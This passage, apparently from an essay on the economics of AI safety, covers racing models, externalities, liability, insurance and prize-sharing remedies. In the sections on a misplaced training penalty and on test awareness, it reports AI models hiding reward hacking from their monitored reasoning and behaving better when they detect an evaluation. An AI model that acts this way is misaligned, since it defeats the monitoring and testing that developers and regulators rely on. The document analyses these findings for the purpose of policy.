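The first dollar it spends would reduce its expected loss by exactly one dollar, and each later dollar by less, so it gains nothing by spending and the risk stays at 10 percent. Society would minimise s + 800 + 200e^(−s/2), which is lowest when 100e^(−s/2) = 1. That gives s = 2 ln 100, or about 9.2, and a risk of 8.02 percent.

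The extra $9.2 billion is still well worth spending, because it cuts society's expected loss by $198 billion. But an expected loss of $802 billion remains. The critics' point is that even a government that corrected the developer's spending perfectly would remove only about a fifth of the danger.

The economist can answer with the same numbers, because the externality also affects whether anyone should build the system. Suppose the developer expects to gain $50 billion from it and society as a whole expects to gain $500 billion, not counting losses from a catastrophe.

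| $ billion | Developer's own account | Society's account |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from the system | 50 | 500 |
| Best level of safety spending | 0 | 9.2 |
| Expected loss from a catastrophe | 10 | 802 |
| Net result of building | +40 | −311 |

The developer builds the system because it expects a net gain of $40 billion. Society would be better off without the system, even with the best possible spending on safety. If the developer had to count everyone's losses, it would not build the system, and the risk from this system would fall from 10 percent to zero.

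The externality does more harm here than in the original example, where society lost about $189 billion because the developer spent too little on safety. Here the developer builds a system and spends nothing on safety, which gives society an expected gain of $500 billion and an expected loss of $1,000 billion. Society can expect to be $500 billion worse off than if the developer had built nothing. Not knowing how to make AI safe therefore makes incentives matter more, as long as developers can choose not to build it.

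A technical researcher may reply that leaving a system unbuilt does not align it. Society would lose the $500 billion of benefits, and someone would have to stop every developer from building while the floor stayed at 8 percent. On these numbers, building would benefit society only if the floor fell below about 4.9 percent, and only research can lower it.

But incentives also affect who pays for that research. Suppose a project could lower the floor from 8 to 2 percent. The developer would still spend nothing on its own precautions, and its expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $4 billion, so it would pay at most $6 billion for the project. Society, which previously did best by not building the system, could now gain $289 billion by building it. If the project cost $20 billion, it would be worth funding for society, but the developer would turn it down.

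This reply fails if no amount of research would lower the floor, because restraint would then be the only protection and would have to last indefinitely. Yudkowsky's remark about the textbook suggests that even he thinks research could lower it, though he expects the research to take far longer than developers will allow.

### Christiano and Critch on what cooperation is for

In 2021 Critch published stories about how interactions among AI systems and institutions could end badly. In them, companies adopt less reliably aligned AI because it is more capable. Competition keeps pushing them in this direction until their shareholders can no longer collect any profit. Christiano replied, and their exchange is still one of the clearest arguments between the two sides.

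Christiano agreed with much of it. He thought that people's ability to make mutually beneficial deals mattered in almost any story about human extinction, and that AI could make such deals easier or harder. But he saw no real sense in which cooperation was itself the problem, because every story of failure involved some other problem that people would want to cooperate to solve. The landholders on Hirshleifer's island, for example, need to cooperate because the sea is rising, and they also need to know how to build a wall.

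Christiano thought the other problem in Critch's stories was direct alignment. If each company's systems had reliably done what its owners wanted, the owners would not have lost their profits. He also argued that the stories were a reason to do alignment research. The companies were evidently giving up some alignment to get more capability, and they would give up less if research let them align their systems with less loss of capability.

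Critch denied holding the view that Christiano attacked. His closest view was that "failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", and he thought that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano replied that they broadly agreed. He would have said that people are more likely to align AI if they understand more about how to do it, coordinate better on deploying aligned systems, or are wiser. Critch also agreed with another commenter that such stories would stop being plausible if either the technical failure or the coordination failure went away.

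Christiano and Critch still disagreed about where more work would do the most good. Christiano thought alignment research was a more cost-effective way to align AI than improving cooperation, though better cooperation would also help with many other problems. Critch had written that several popular kinds of alignment research did little to protect humanity, and he wanted more people to work on cooperation, which he thought almost nobody was doing.

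Critch's case rested partly on his earlier claim that reliability matters so much when companies decide whether to deploy new technology that one could treat it as the only factor. If so, research that made AI more reliable would mainly lead companies to deploy it sooner. Christiano pointed out that this did not fit the stories, in which companies choose less reliable systems because they are more capable.

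Critch explained that he meant a company would deploy a system once it was reliable enough, rather than make it as reliable as possible. He expected that "enough" would by default mean enough to preserve or increase the company's advantage over its competitors, which could be far less than humanity needs to keep control of its economy.

A hypothetical shipping company will let an AI agent handle its bookings once the agent makes no more than one serious mistake per 1,000, because the agent is then cheaper than its staff. Researchers find a method that halves any agent's mistakes. If Critch is right, the company uses the method to bring in a more powerful agent that would otherwise have made two mistakes per 1,000. Customers see as many mistakes as before, but the more powerful system is in use sooner. If Christiano is right, the company weighs the cost of each mistake against the cost of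 preventing it. Prevention is now cheaper, so the company buys more of it, and customers may see one mistake per 1,500.

Neither account implies that the company will choose the level of reliability that is best for everyone, because some of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people. But in Christiano's account, technical research makes the world safer even if incentives don't change, whereas in Critch's, most of the benefit goes into speed unless someone raises the threshold.

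Christiano doubted that they could agree and was happy to leave the question to readers. Critch accepted this, noting that non-disclosure agreements covered much of the information about companies' policies. Later evidence slightly supports Critch's view. Rabanser and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026 the accuracy of AI agents rose quickly while their reliability improved only a little. A threshold would produce this pattern, but it would also occur if developers wanted reliable agents and did not know how to make them.

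Neither Critch nor Christiano fits neatly into a technical or an economic camp. Critch wanted more technical work on cooperation. He gave blockchain contracts, which carry out their terms automatically, as an early example of an invention that changes how people cooperate. Christiano thought improving cooperation among existing people and institutions was generally more valuable than studying cooperation among AI systems.

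By November 2026, the speed of development was central to Christiano's worries. He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and would be significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went at full speed. He wanted the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, a lab that saw its systems going wrong might be unable to slow down, because whoever had stolen them would carry on. Christiano still thinks nobody has a dependable method of alignment, but in this argument the thief poses the same problem as a rival who cannot be held to an agreement.

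### If the winner dies too

In 2021 Christiano also compared cooperation with other ways of improving human decisions, and ranked it below making people's beliefs more accurate. One reason to agree with him about AI is that a developer wouldn't profit from killing everyone the way a factory profits from polluting a river, because the developer's own staff and owners would die too. If superintelligence is that dangerous, a developer that builds it is mistaken about its own interests. On this view the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, and the remedy is to correct the mistake. This view would also explain why Grace finds it so puzzling that the people racing to build AI don't simply stop.

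An example shows when this is right. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If it works, the first to build it gains 10. In a catastrophe, both lose 10. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one or both build. The table gives A's expected payoff.

| Chance of catastrophe | Neither builds | Only A builds | Both build | Only B builds |
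|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 60% | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The objection is correct if building is certain to cause catastrophe. Developer A can then never do better by building, and it does much worse if B would have held back. Only a developer that misjudged the danger or did not care about the result would go ahead.

At 40 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Building gets A 2 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −1 instead of −4 if B builds. Both developers know the exact danger and expect to lose from the race, yet each does better by joining it. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model race in this range, although they expect AGI to harm them. At 60 percent, the game becomes an assurance game because A now prefers to hold back if B does. Similarly, a high enough hazard makes a safe pace stable for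 the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The closer the danger is to certain, the less the developers need to trust each other. If the danger is 60 percent, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that B will. At 90 percent, a 6 percent chance is enough. So people who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone have good reason to concentrate on persuading developers of it, because developers who were persuaded would find it fairly easy to stop.

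Those who think the danger is serious but far from certain can't rely on persuasion in the same way, because a developer could understand the risk perfectly and still race. This could happen when the risk falls within the range that creates a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for the developer compared with the value of winning. If a catastrophe were nine times as bad as winning is good, the range would be about 5 to 10 percent, well within what leading researchers discuss.

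Mistaken belief and bad incentives can also work together. Suppose A puts the danger at 90 percent, while B puts it at 20 percent and will build whatever A does. By its own estimate, A expects a payoff of −9 if it stays out and −8.5 if it builds, because building adds a small chance that everything goes well and A wins. A therefore builds a system that it thinks is 90 percent likely to ruin it. The problem may have started with B's mistaken belief, but A has made no mistake, so correcting A's beliefs would not help.

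Coxon described a similar situation when he left Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, he said that researchers inside the labs see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Getting them to stop would take a change in what they expect of their rivals, or in what those rivals believe.

Changing B's mind may be difficult for the same reason Yudkowsky expects alignment to be difficult. People usually correct their beliefs about a danger after seeing the harm, and in this case the harm would leave nobody to learn from it. Smaller accidents help, as OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion showed, but a confident developer can treat each one as a fault it has now fixed. Critch cautioned in his exchange with Christiano that some accurate beliefs make cooperation harder, because a player who learns that its rival is about to defect has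 a reason to defect too.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Some failures seem to have nothing to do with rivals or with anyone's view of the danger. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a mistake Google made in training a much smaller model than Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in October 2026. Google meant to penalise the smaller model for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might change a test so that its faulty program passes. Google accidentally also applied the penalty to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

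Developers read this reasoning to find out whether a model is cheating, and a shortcut is easy to catch when the model mentions it. Once the penalty applied to the reasoning too, the model could avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and training favours whichever raises the score.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its answers that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

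If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number hidden rose from about 11 to about 46. On that assumption, the model became about four times as likely to cheat without saying so. In a comparable run, the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the misplaced penalty caused the change.

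Google had nothing to gain from this accident, which made its own model harder to monitor, and no competitor was better off for being careful. A company with no rivals, a charity or a government laboratory could have made the same mistake. A fine would have given Google a stronger reason to avoid it, but Google already wanted to. Anyone who thinks most alignment failures will be like this one will expect better incentives to help little.

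The usual reply is that haste makes such mistakes more likely. If one training run in 50 contains a hidden error of this kind, a developer that makes 100 runs a year without reviewing them will have about two undetected errors a year. If a week's review of each run would catch four out of five of these errors, the developer would instead have about two undetected errors every five years. Although the errors are technical, the decision to spend a week on each review is economic, and a developer that is a few weeks ahead of its closest rival may decide against it.

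The Google case supports this reply only weakly. The affected run was small and was not part of any model that Google sells, so there was little commercial pressure to rush it. The engineers may have overlooked something, as people do even in laboratories with no competitors. A slower pace would probably have reduced such errors across the industry, but it might not have prevented this one.

Incentives matter more after an error has been made. Google published its figures, so other developers can now check their own training for the same fault with almost no effort or expense. Most of that benefit goes to Google's competitors and their customers, while Google has to admit the mistake. Economists would therefore expect companies to publish fewer accounts of their errors than would be useful, leaving other developers to repeat the unreported ones.

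More time would not have helped developers catch everything they missed. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, an ability that could let a model hide its intentions. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist. A later release would have been safer only if somebody had thought of the test in the meantime.

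## If only one half of the problem were solved, what danger would remain?

Suppose every frontier developer agreed to go as slowly as safety required, but their researchers learned nothing from the extra time. Or suppose somebody published a method that aligned any system at no cost, but the developers kept racing. Neither case is likely, but together they help show how much each half of the problem matters on its own.

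### Full cooperation without safety progress

Slowing down has a cost even when everyone does it. In Gan's model of prizes and shared hazard, every month that a capable model is in use adds some danger, because the model has another month in which to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model adds more, because nobody yet knows what the new model is like. For each level of capability, the hazard is roughly

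(h × months spent at that level + k) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger per month of use, k is the danger of advancing to that level, and S is what safety researchers have learned by then. Going slowly increases the number of months and leaves k alone. It reduces the danger only if S grows enough to make up for this.

For example, let h be 1 percent a month and k be 3 percent. A fast lab that spends six months at this level adds a hazard of 9 percent, and a slow lab that spends 12 months there adds 15 percent. Now suppose the slow lab reaches this level a year later and spends that extra year on safety research. In Gan's model, a year's work leaves about 36 percent of the later danger, so the slow lab's hazard falls to 5.4 percent. If its researchers learn nothing in that year, the hazard stays at 15 percent, and the lab would have been safer moving fast.

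Gan finds that without safety learning, labs would put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, whether they race or follow a common rule. Gan's equations then give a 99.4 percent chance of catastrophe, and perfect cooperation doesn't reduce it.

This result depends on the assumption that labs can choose how fast to reach the last level of capability but can't stop before it. The model also assumes that the danger ends there, because an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control could help align its successors. That second assumption is hard to believe if safety research has produced no knowledge.

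Labs that could stop would be much safer halting at the first level in the model, where AI can automate software engineering. The danger from use there is only about 0.24 percent a month, or just under 3 percent a year, and an indefinite halt would take about 180 years to become as dangerous as going ahead. The labs in the model would not agree to this, since they are paid only when they finish, but the public might prefer it. Cooperation could therefore still prevent most of the danger without any technical progress, if people were willing to give up the more capable systems until the technical problem was solved.

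If they are not, the value of slowing down depends on how much researchers learn. Gan (2026) considers a single regulated lab in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The lab spends half of its computing power on capability research and 14.8 percent on safety. A small cut in capability research gives the lab more time to learn but also keeps it exposed to risk for longer. At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, the benefit from learning is more than five times the harm from exposure. At a tenth of that productivity, the harm exceeds the benefit, so the cut makes a catastrophe more likely. The benefit and harm are equal at about 16 percent of the assumed productivity.

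Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The paper asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly danger near 1 percent and to delay development by no more than a year. Without protection, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take just over 17 months even with all the lab's computing power. Development can last at most 30 months, so if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

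The one-year limit exists because a rival might catch up. Full cooperation would remove the limit, and the lab could then wait as long as it needed. But if safety research were only a tenth as productive, the lab would have to wait more than 14 years.

### A free and reliable method of alignment

Suppose a method exists that makes any AI system do what its operator intends, needs no extra money or time, and doesn't make the system less capable. With no alignment tax, developers would adopt it without a law or an agreement. The danger in Gan's model is misalignment, which would disappear, and labs under a common rule would go as fast as they could because delay would only postpone their profits.

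Much depends on the method requiring no extra time or money. If it took three months to apply, a developer two months ahead of its rival would lose its lead by using it properly. One reply is that a developer would never skip a step on which its own survival depended. A developer is unlikely to skip the method deliberately when the danger is obvious, but if hurried, it might still apply the method badly or decide that a particular system didn't need it.

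Even a free method would not stop the indifferent manager from polarising his users, because it would secure direct alignment but not social alignment. Nor would it settle conflicts between operators. Imagine ten fishing companies that share a bay, each with an AI agent that reliably pursues its owner's profit. An extra boat earns a company 5 but depletes the stock, which costs the ten companies 20 between them. Since its owner bears only 2 of that cost, every agent sends a boat. Each company then gains 5 from its own boat and loses 20 from all ten, so it ends up 15 worse off even though its agent did what it wanted.

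The same agents might instead negotiate a fishing limit and check that everyone kept to it, perhaps far more cheaply than the owners could. Reliable agents would make such deals easier because each side could trust its own negotiator. But somebody would still have to want a deal, and people not involved in the negotiations, such as those who will fish the bay in 30 years, would have no agent to represent them.

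Misuse would remain a danger, though its form would change. A developer with full control of its system could make it refuse to help build a weapon without also refusing harmless questions about chemistry, so the commercial cost of safeguards would fall. These safeguards would protect people from a malicious customer, but not from a malicious developer or someone who can download the model and give it new instructions. A system that obeys reliably is also more useful to a criminal than one that sometimes ignores its instructions.

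The most serious remaining danger may be the concentration of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse orders or go on strike. A company or government whose AI systems did all that work and always obeyed would need far fewer people's consent. If those systems also gave it much better weapons and research than anyone else had, a regulator might be unable to enforce a law against it. Giving everyone a copy of the model would not necessarily help, since whoever owned the most chips could run the most copies, and it would also put the model in the hands of violent people.

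People who lost their jobs to such systems would lose bargaining power too. Governments that rely on oil revenue often serve their citizens badly, partly because they don't depend on taxing citizens' work. An economy run by AI could have the same effect in many more countries. A basic income would help, but it would last only as long as those who controlled the wealth chose to pay it. People in countries without an AI industry would depend on the generosity of foreigners.

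How much danger this leaves is a matter of judgement. There would be no risk of an AI system taking over against everyone's wishes, which many technical researchers consider most of the danger of extinction. The remaining problems are older, and governments have laws and treaties to deal with them. But those laws and treaties depend on no company or country being too strong to be bound by them, and free alignment could make that less true.

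### Racing labs use safety gains to go faster

In Gan's model, labs under a common rule go at full speed if researchers learn nothing, because waiting doesn't help, or if alignment is free, because there is nothing to wait for. Coordinating on speed is valuable only when safety research works but takes time.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe at different levels of productivity, where 1 is the level Gan assumes. The first row follows from Gan's equations, and Gan reports the others.

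| Productivity of safety research | Labs stay at their original speed | Labs race | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 89.1% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 66.1% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 59.1% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 44.0% | 3.5% |

Better safety research makes racing labs safer, but less than it would if they didn't speed up. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the labs kept their original speed, the danger would fall by 12 percentage points. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, which offsets about a quarter of the gain, so the danger falls by only 9 points. Across the higher levels of productivity in the table, the response offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual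 example is a driver who goes faster in a car with better brakes.

Once safety research has removed more of the danger, a month's delay has less left to remove, so the labs speed up until delay again removes enough to meet the racing hurdle of 8.3 percent a month. Most of that hurdle comes from the contest for the prize, which better safety research doesn't change.

Critch expected most of the benefit of successful alignment research to go into speed. In Gan's model, racing labs put two thirds to three quarters of it into safety, which is closer to what Christiano expected. But even if alignment research were twice as productive as assumed, the labs would face a 44 percent chance of catastrophe, which a common rule would cut to 3.5 percent.

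The rule that raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the danger under racing from 75 to 53.6 percent. Gan's equations would put the danger at about 46 percent if the labs kept to their original speed, but they respond by spending the other 75 percent on capability research, which again cancels about a quarter of the gain.

Two assumptions limit how far to trust these numbers. Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of that power, so five times as much makes them learn only 1.6 times as fast. If safety research made better use of computing power, the requirement would achieve more. Gan also assumes that labs ignore revenue from customers during the race, so they can spend 75 percent on research and leave their customers nothing. A real company needs revenue to pay its bills,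 so it would probably speed up less.

### Taking safety research from customers' share

In the compute paper, Gan counts what customers lose. The regulated lab keeps half of its computing power in capability research, so every new level of capability arrives on time. The extra safety research comes out of the 45 percent that would have served customers. Gan puts the loss at no more than 11.5 percent of the value customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of service.

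With that limit, the lab can raise its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Doing most of the safety work early reduces it further, to 51 percent under the best schedule Gan found. That schedule starts with more than a third of computing power on safety and falls to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, about 15 months into the 18. In a milder scenario where the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent.

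Customers give up less when the work is done early, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. Early work is also more useful, because what researchers learn in the first month protects against every later danger. This assumes that lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones, which Yudkowsky doubts.

The 51 percent is also optimistic because Gan models one lab with a fixed research share, so the lab can't respond by going faster. If racing between labs offset 26 to 34 percent of the gain, as in the other paper, the chance of catastrophe would be about 57 to 59 percent.

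Sacrifices by customers cannot replace slowing capability research. If customers gave up 69 percent of the value of their service during the takeoff period, the danger would still be 30 percent. A rule that could also slow this research would reduce the danger to 21 percent for the same loss to customers.

Whether the next chip for safety should come from customers or from capability research depends partly on whether the research chips can serve customers once the takeoff period is over. If they all can, prolonging that period is expensive, and the chip should come from customers. If none can, it should come from capability research. The choice also depends on how chips are divided now. When capability research already uses more than 64 percent of a lab's computing power, moving a little of it to safety causes so little delay that the chip should come from research in either case. According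 to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

### An agreement needs something to measure

Developers who want to cooperate and have some useful safety methods still need to know how dangerous a particular system is. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, treats this risk evaluation as a separate requirement from safety progress and capability restraint.

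Parties can't hold each other to a safety standard that no test can check. In the assurance game, each developer will be careful if it can see that the other is. A developer can see whether a rival has released a model or bought more chips. But if the agreement requires aligned models, each developer must be able to tell whether the other's model is aligned, and how to do that is part of the unsolved technical problem. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this difficulty because both know how far safety knowledge has advanced and therefore what pace is safe.

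Some rules take less knowledge to enforce than others. Gan notes that to enforce a pause on training, an inspector has to confirm that no computing power is being used to train or improve models. To enforce a minimum share for safety research, the inspector also has to tell which research is about safety. To enforce a ceiling on danger, the inspector has to assess the danger itself.

That assessment can't be made from experience alone. A system with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without one. A system ten times safer has a 99 percent chance, so a quiet year barely helps to tell them apart.

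Developers therefore rely on tests, which a capable model may recognise. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that at least one model behaves differently when it notices a test. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and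 used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

If two developers had agreed to release only models that cheated in fewer than 10 percent of attempts, Fable 5.2 would pass with the extra line and fail badly without it. Its developer could report the passing result and a rival could call that a breach of the agreement, without either being dishonest.

Anthropic does look for this problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43 percent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal state showed that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how much. Without that information, another developer can't correct the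 test results for this effect.

A rule about computing power removes the need to test a model's intentions, but it has its own measurement problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects most research to mix safety with capability, and companies know much more than inspectors about which is which. It suggests making companies publish the code and results of the work they count as safety research. A company that used computing power meant for safety to make its models more capable would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But companies would probably keep their best code out of the published experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter.

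The compute paper gives a rough idea of how much this confusion could raise the chance of catastrophe. Gan supposes that a regulator must fix each use's share of computing power before knowing how safety research works. If safety research doesn't also advance capability, the regulator's ignorance adds at most 0.15 percentage points to that chance in the main comparison. If it does, the increase can reach 5.9 points when all the research chips can later serve customers, because the regulator would have asked for more safety work had it known how little customers would lose by it.

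### Estimates that depend on political will

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much a determined government could reduce the risk. Its scenario is the source of Gan's 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The group thinks the chance could fall to around 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China, if independent assessors judged each company's risk and the US government enforced a limit on it. With three companies, this would allow each one a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. The group compares this with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

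These are judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. On its figures, strong regulation in one country would remove a little under half of the danger. Much of the remaining danger arises because a country that does not yet know how to align its systems has little time to learn when a rival is close behind.

Other forecasters disagree widely about the starting point. Gan reports that Greenblatt also gave 75 percent in 2025, for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, whereas in 2022 the group Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 percent. Samotsvety's estimate includes futures in which developers slow down or never build such systems, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

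Gan's models assume the fall from 75 to 40 percent, so they don't provide independent support for it. Gan set the productivity of safety research at the level where a year's pause at the start of the takeoff period would reduce the danger by exactly that much. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would achieve less should expect slowing down to help less than it does in Gan's models.

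## Which remedies follow from the economic framing, and would they work?

If developers take too little care because other people bear most of the harm, the textbook remedy is to charge them for the risk they create. A charge has a clear advantage over a lawsuit because developers pay it before the harm occurs, and a catastrophe could leave nobody to collect damages.

The size of the charge matters a great deal in Gan's model of three racing labs. If a regulator charges each lab for the loss that its speed threatens to the other two, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent. This charge removes the hazard externality among the labs, but they still compete in the race.

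Gan does not calculate the effect of a charge that also covers the public's losses, but it can be derived from the same equations. A lab gains about 2.75 percent of its stake by finishing a month sooner, while labs under a common rule keep slowing down until another month would reduce the hazard by only 0.25 percent. The first figure is 11 times the second, so the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if the charge made each of them count a loss 11 times as large as their combined stakes. The public's losses in a real catastrophe could easily be that large, so a large enough charge could in principle offset the contest too.

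In practice, nobody can directly measure a lab's monthly hazard, so a regulator would have to charge for something it can measure, such as computing power. Pinter's example shows that a charge on AI capacity can help in one sector and do harm in another. A charge on computing power would also make labs' safety research more expensive, since that research uses computing power too.

### Liability and insurance

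In the earlier example, full liability for a $10 trillion catastrophe changed nothing for the $100 billion developer, because a court could not take more than the developer owned. Tan proposes requiring developers to place a large sum with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond before they deploy AGI. A developer would get the money back once its system had proved safe, but would lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Tan rejects a penalty imposed only after a catastrophe, because there might be nobody alive to pay it.

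An invented example shows how this changes the race in Tan's model. Two players can each deploy an AGI at a cost of 10. The AGI is safe with a probability of 80 percent, and otherwise each player loses 100. A catastrophe costs the second player as much as the first, so neither counts it when deciding whether to go first. A player deploys once AGI is worth more than

(cost + chance of failure × liability) / (chance of success × (1 − 2 × loser's share)),

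where the loser's share is the part of the prize that goes to the player who did not deploy. With no liability and nothing for the loser, this comes to 10/0.8, or 12.5. But a failure would cost the two players 200 between them, so for the pair of them deployment is not worthwhile until AGI is worth 62.5.

| Liability if the AGI fails | Loser's share of the prize | Value at which a player deploys |
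|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 0 | 20% | 20.8 |
| 0 | 40% | 62.5 |
| 100 | 20% | 62.5 |

A liability of 200, twice each player's own loss, delays deployment until it is worthwhile for both players. Half that liability closes half the gap. The model excludes the public's losses, and including them would raise the appropriate liability.

Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The deposit would work best against disasters that people survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. But a smaller deposit might be enough. The formula assumes that a developer loses the deposit only if its AGI fails, whereas under the proposal anyone who deploys without a certificate loses it. A developer that is certain to lose 40 has as much reason to wait as one with a 20 percent chance of losing 200. The remedy then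 depends on whether the certifier can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Even then, a developer that expects AGI to bring lasting dominance may be willing to lose the deposit.

Compulsory insurance would collect premiums in advance. Suppose the $100 billion developer had to buy $500 billion of cover for harm to other people, at a premium equal to the expected payout. It would then take a $600 billion loss into account. By the formula in the earlier example, it would spend $6.8 billion on safety instead of $3.2 billion, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 2 percent to 0.33 percent.

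Insurance works as a remedy only if the premium falls when the developer becomes more careful. Insurers can inspect a factory's sprinklers and look up how often factories burn down, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. An insurer would also have no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because it would never have to pay the claim.

### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by developers to share any enormous profits from AI. It reduces the reward for arriving first. In the table, giving the loser 40 percent of the prize delays deployment as much as a liability of 200 does, and so does combining a 20 percent share with a liability of 100. The share has to rise with the danger, so if a catastrophe cost each player 1,000 instead of 100, the loser would need about 49 percent.

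Sharing the prize would also lower the risk in Gan's model. If the winner had to split half of it equally among the three labs, the part still at stake would fall from half of the industry's value to a quarter. For a prize of that size, Gan reports a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, down from 75 percent.

If the same half went to the public, the labs would slow down less. Under Gan's formula, the racing hurdle is 5.8 percent a month in that case, 4.5 percent when the labs share the money, and 8.3 percent without a clause. A lab that gets money even if it loses the race has more to lose in a catastrophe. Voters may find it hard to accept that the more effective clause benefits the losing companies rather than humanity.

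Money also does little to restrain a developer that races because it distrusts its rival's precautions. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. Suppose a player in the example believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. By going first, it avoids an expected loss of 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. It would therefore deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, and a worse potential catastrophe would make it more eager to go first. If both players reason this way, at least one of them is wrong about whose AGI is safer.

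### Paying for safety

Governments can also subsidize safety rather than charge developers for risk. In the original example of the externality, the developer bears 1 percent of society's loss. If the government paid 99 percent of the developer's safety costs, the developer would therefore spend $12.4 billion, the best amount for society. Taxpayers would pay about $12.3 billion of that to avoid $198 billion in expected losses. If the government paid 90 percent, the developer would spend only $7.8 billion.

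A subsidy does not stop anyone from building a system that society would be better off without. In the version of the example where safety spending can remove only a fifth of the danger, the 99 percent subsidy would raise that spending to the best level. Society would still expect to lose $311 billion, while the developer's expected gain from building would rise slightly, from $40 billion to about $42 billion.

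Public money can also pay for safety research that every developer can use but no single developer has enough reason to fund. Economists' models differ on how racing developers would respond. In Gan's model, labs go faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better safety research can end the race because it raises the pace at which firms can develop safely, so a firm gives up less by keeping to that pace.

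In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier example, where safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are hazards of 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advanced at 0.8 of top speed, their formulas would lower the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, firms that might have raced would then keep to the safe pace. This result differs from Gan's largely because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, while Gan's labs cannot. Research funding may therefore achieve more if developers also have to disclose how capable their unreleased models are.

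### One lab's restraint and a common rule

A developer worried about the race could slow down and hope that others follow. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors do follow if the commitment is convincing, and the slower race can leave every firm better off.

Gan finds that the response depends on the prize. When one lab eases off, each rival becomes more likely to win. A head start then does more for its odds, which is a reason to hurry, but it also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to wait. If the restraint is slight, rivals slow down only when the prize is worth more than

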